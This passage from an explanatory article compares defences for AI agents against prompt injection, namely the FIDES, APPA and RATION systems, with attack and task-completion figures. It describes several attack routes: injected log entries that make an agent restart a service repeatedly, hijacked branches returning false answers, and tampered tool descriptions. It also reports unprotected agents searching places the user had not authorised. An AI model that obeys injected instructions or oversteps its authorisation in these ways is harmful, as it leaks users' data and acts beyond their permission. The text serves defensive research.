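The rules on labels alone stopped every attack, even in the ordinary agent. The placeholders mainly help an agent finish more tasks under those rules.

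The zeros also depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which ensured that the labels covered every place an attack could appear. In a real mailbox, someone has to decide which senders and fields to trust without knowing where the next attack will appear.

### APPA: finding another way after a block

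Labels only become stricter as an agent reads more, so they can block harmless messages. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent checks that an employee's record is on file, logs a ticket and then emails a routine update to the whole company. The update contains nothing secret, but once the agent has read the record, it can only send messages to people who are allowed to see that record, so the layer blocks the update.

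APPA uses similar labels and tells the agent how the policy allows it to proceed. The agent might complete a missing step, request approval for that exact call, or pass the data through a trusted program that removes personal details. It can also open a branch, a temporary copy of the conversation. The branch reads the record and returns a restricted answer such as "on file: yes", and the software then discards the branch. The main conversation never contains the record, so the agent can still write to everyone.

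A hijacked branch can still return "yes" when the answer is no, so whoever sets up the system must decide whether to trust such answers. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo what it did outside the conversation, such as sending a message.

APPA checks both the conversation's current label and the label that a call would produce. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. Kravchenko and colleagues built a test tool that reads a confidential document and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check on only the current label would allow the email.

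No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection. The runs covered AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark with 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that the researchers wrote to test APPA's features. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 235 of 720 runs on AgentThreatBench. In half of those runs, the system instructions encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, which makes the attacks stronger than usual.

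Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 unprotected runs on AgentDojo's office tasks. But on AgentThreatBench, attacks succeeded against the same model, also unprotected, in 17 of 120 runs with ordinary instructions. Its clean record on AgentDojo and in Hagverdiyev's replay test therefore shows mainly that it resists those particular attacks, not that it resists hijacking in general.

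The researchers also compared APPA with two setups of FIDES, in which attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of Bench-Corp runs. These rates are weak evidence about FIDES itself, because the policies the researchers wrote for it left out several of the limits that Bench-Corp tests.

### RATION: limits that add up over a task

Some harm comes from repeating a permitted call. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. A rule on single calls allows each restart because the agent is permitted to restart the service, but together the restarts keep it offline.

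Before the task starts, RATION uses a language model to extract limits from the user's request, such as a recipient, a maximum payment or a total of three emails. It also sets limits using records of similar tasks, based on which tools they normally need and how many calls, changes and tokens (the units of text a model processes) they use. It sets each threshold so that 95% of the earlier runs stay within it.

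Ordinary code then checks every call. It blocks any call that breaks a limit taken from the request or uses an unusual tool. If a call would exceed a threshold based on past runs, the software holds it, tells the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. With a threshold of eight changes, it would hold the ninth and raise the threshold to 12, then hold the 13th and raise it to 18. These thresholds give the agent a chance to correct itself, but they don't set a firm maximum.

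Across four benchmarks, RATION reduced successful attacks from between 38.7% and 62.5% to between 0% and 16.5%. The highest remaining rate was on DTap, which covers 14 areas of work and uses attacks generated by an AI system. Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
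| Limits on single calls, from the request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also totals, from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also a list of usual tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on single calls accounted for most of the attacks stopped on both benchmarks. Limits on totals stopped clearly more attacks on AgentDyn and slightly more on the telecom tasks, where the thresholds from past runs stopped no further attacks. The order of the controls affects these figures, since each control can stop only the attacks that earlier ones missed.

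Attacks tuned against RATION succeeded more often, at a rate of up to 15.7% on the telecom tasks. Most of the successful ones relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. After Du and colleagues made the software restore the original descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2%.

Totals can also limit overreach. In one test with no attacker, a web page the user had requested was missing. Unprotected agents searched places she hadn't authorised in 83.3% of runs, compared with none of the runs with RATION. But RATION doesn't track what a message contains. Its totals wouldn't stop the message to Ben, because reading one thread and writing to one colleague is a normal amount of activity.

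### How much legitimate work is lost?

The studies measured task completion differently, so their figures are best compared within a row. The FIDES and APPA rows are averages across the published results for each environment or model.

| Protection and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo without attacks | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 90.0% | 70.8% |
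| APPA, Bench-Corp | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| RATION, DTap without attacks | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| RATION, AgentDyn without attacks | 68.3% | 63.3% |

FIDES lost the most, although an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules did even worse, at 41.9%. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES refuses to make payments based on instructions in an untrusted file. A mail assistant would have the same problem whenever a user asked it to do what a client's email requests. GPT-4o also confused the placeholders in some tasks. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

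APPA's small loss on Bench-Corp depends on the alternatives it offers after a block. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the other remedies. No attacks succeeded in any of these tests. The same researchers designed the tasks and the remedies, so the larger loss on AgentThreatBench is probably a better guide to how APPA would do on unfamiliar work. That loss includes some correct answers that the scoring rejected because they lacked an exact phrase.

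RATION's loss on AgentDyn is within the study's margin of error of about 12 points. Du and colleagues also ran Progent on AgentDyn. It let through 2.2% of attacks, but the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks.

FIDES also needs labels on the data that tools return and a policy for each tool that acts on it, while APPA needs a description of what each tool reads, sends and requires. An organisation can add these descriptions gradually, because APPA treats data from an undescribed tool as unknown and blocks a sensitive call that depends on it unless a trusted program can supply the label. In both systems, a wrong label can allow a leak. For instance, an email's recipient list may be out of date if someone has since shared the message more widely.

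RATION needs records of past runs. In the main experiments, the records came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so the thresholds suited those tasks unusually well. For a request unlike any earlier one, RATION permits every tool and uses its loosest thresholds. On the telecom tasks, it also used a third more tokens than an unprotected agent.

Maria could have less work blocked if she used reader labels to trigger an ask rule. If the assistant tried to send Ben something based on Ariel's thread, the layer could show Maria the message with a notice that Ben wasn't a recipient of the original. She could then approve a message with the delivery date and refuse one with the news about his contract, provided she read each message before answering.
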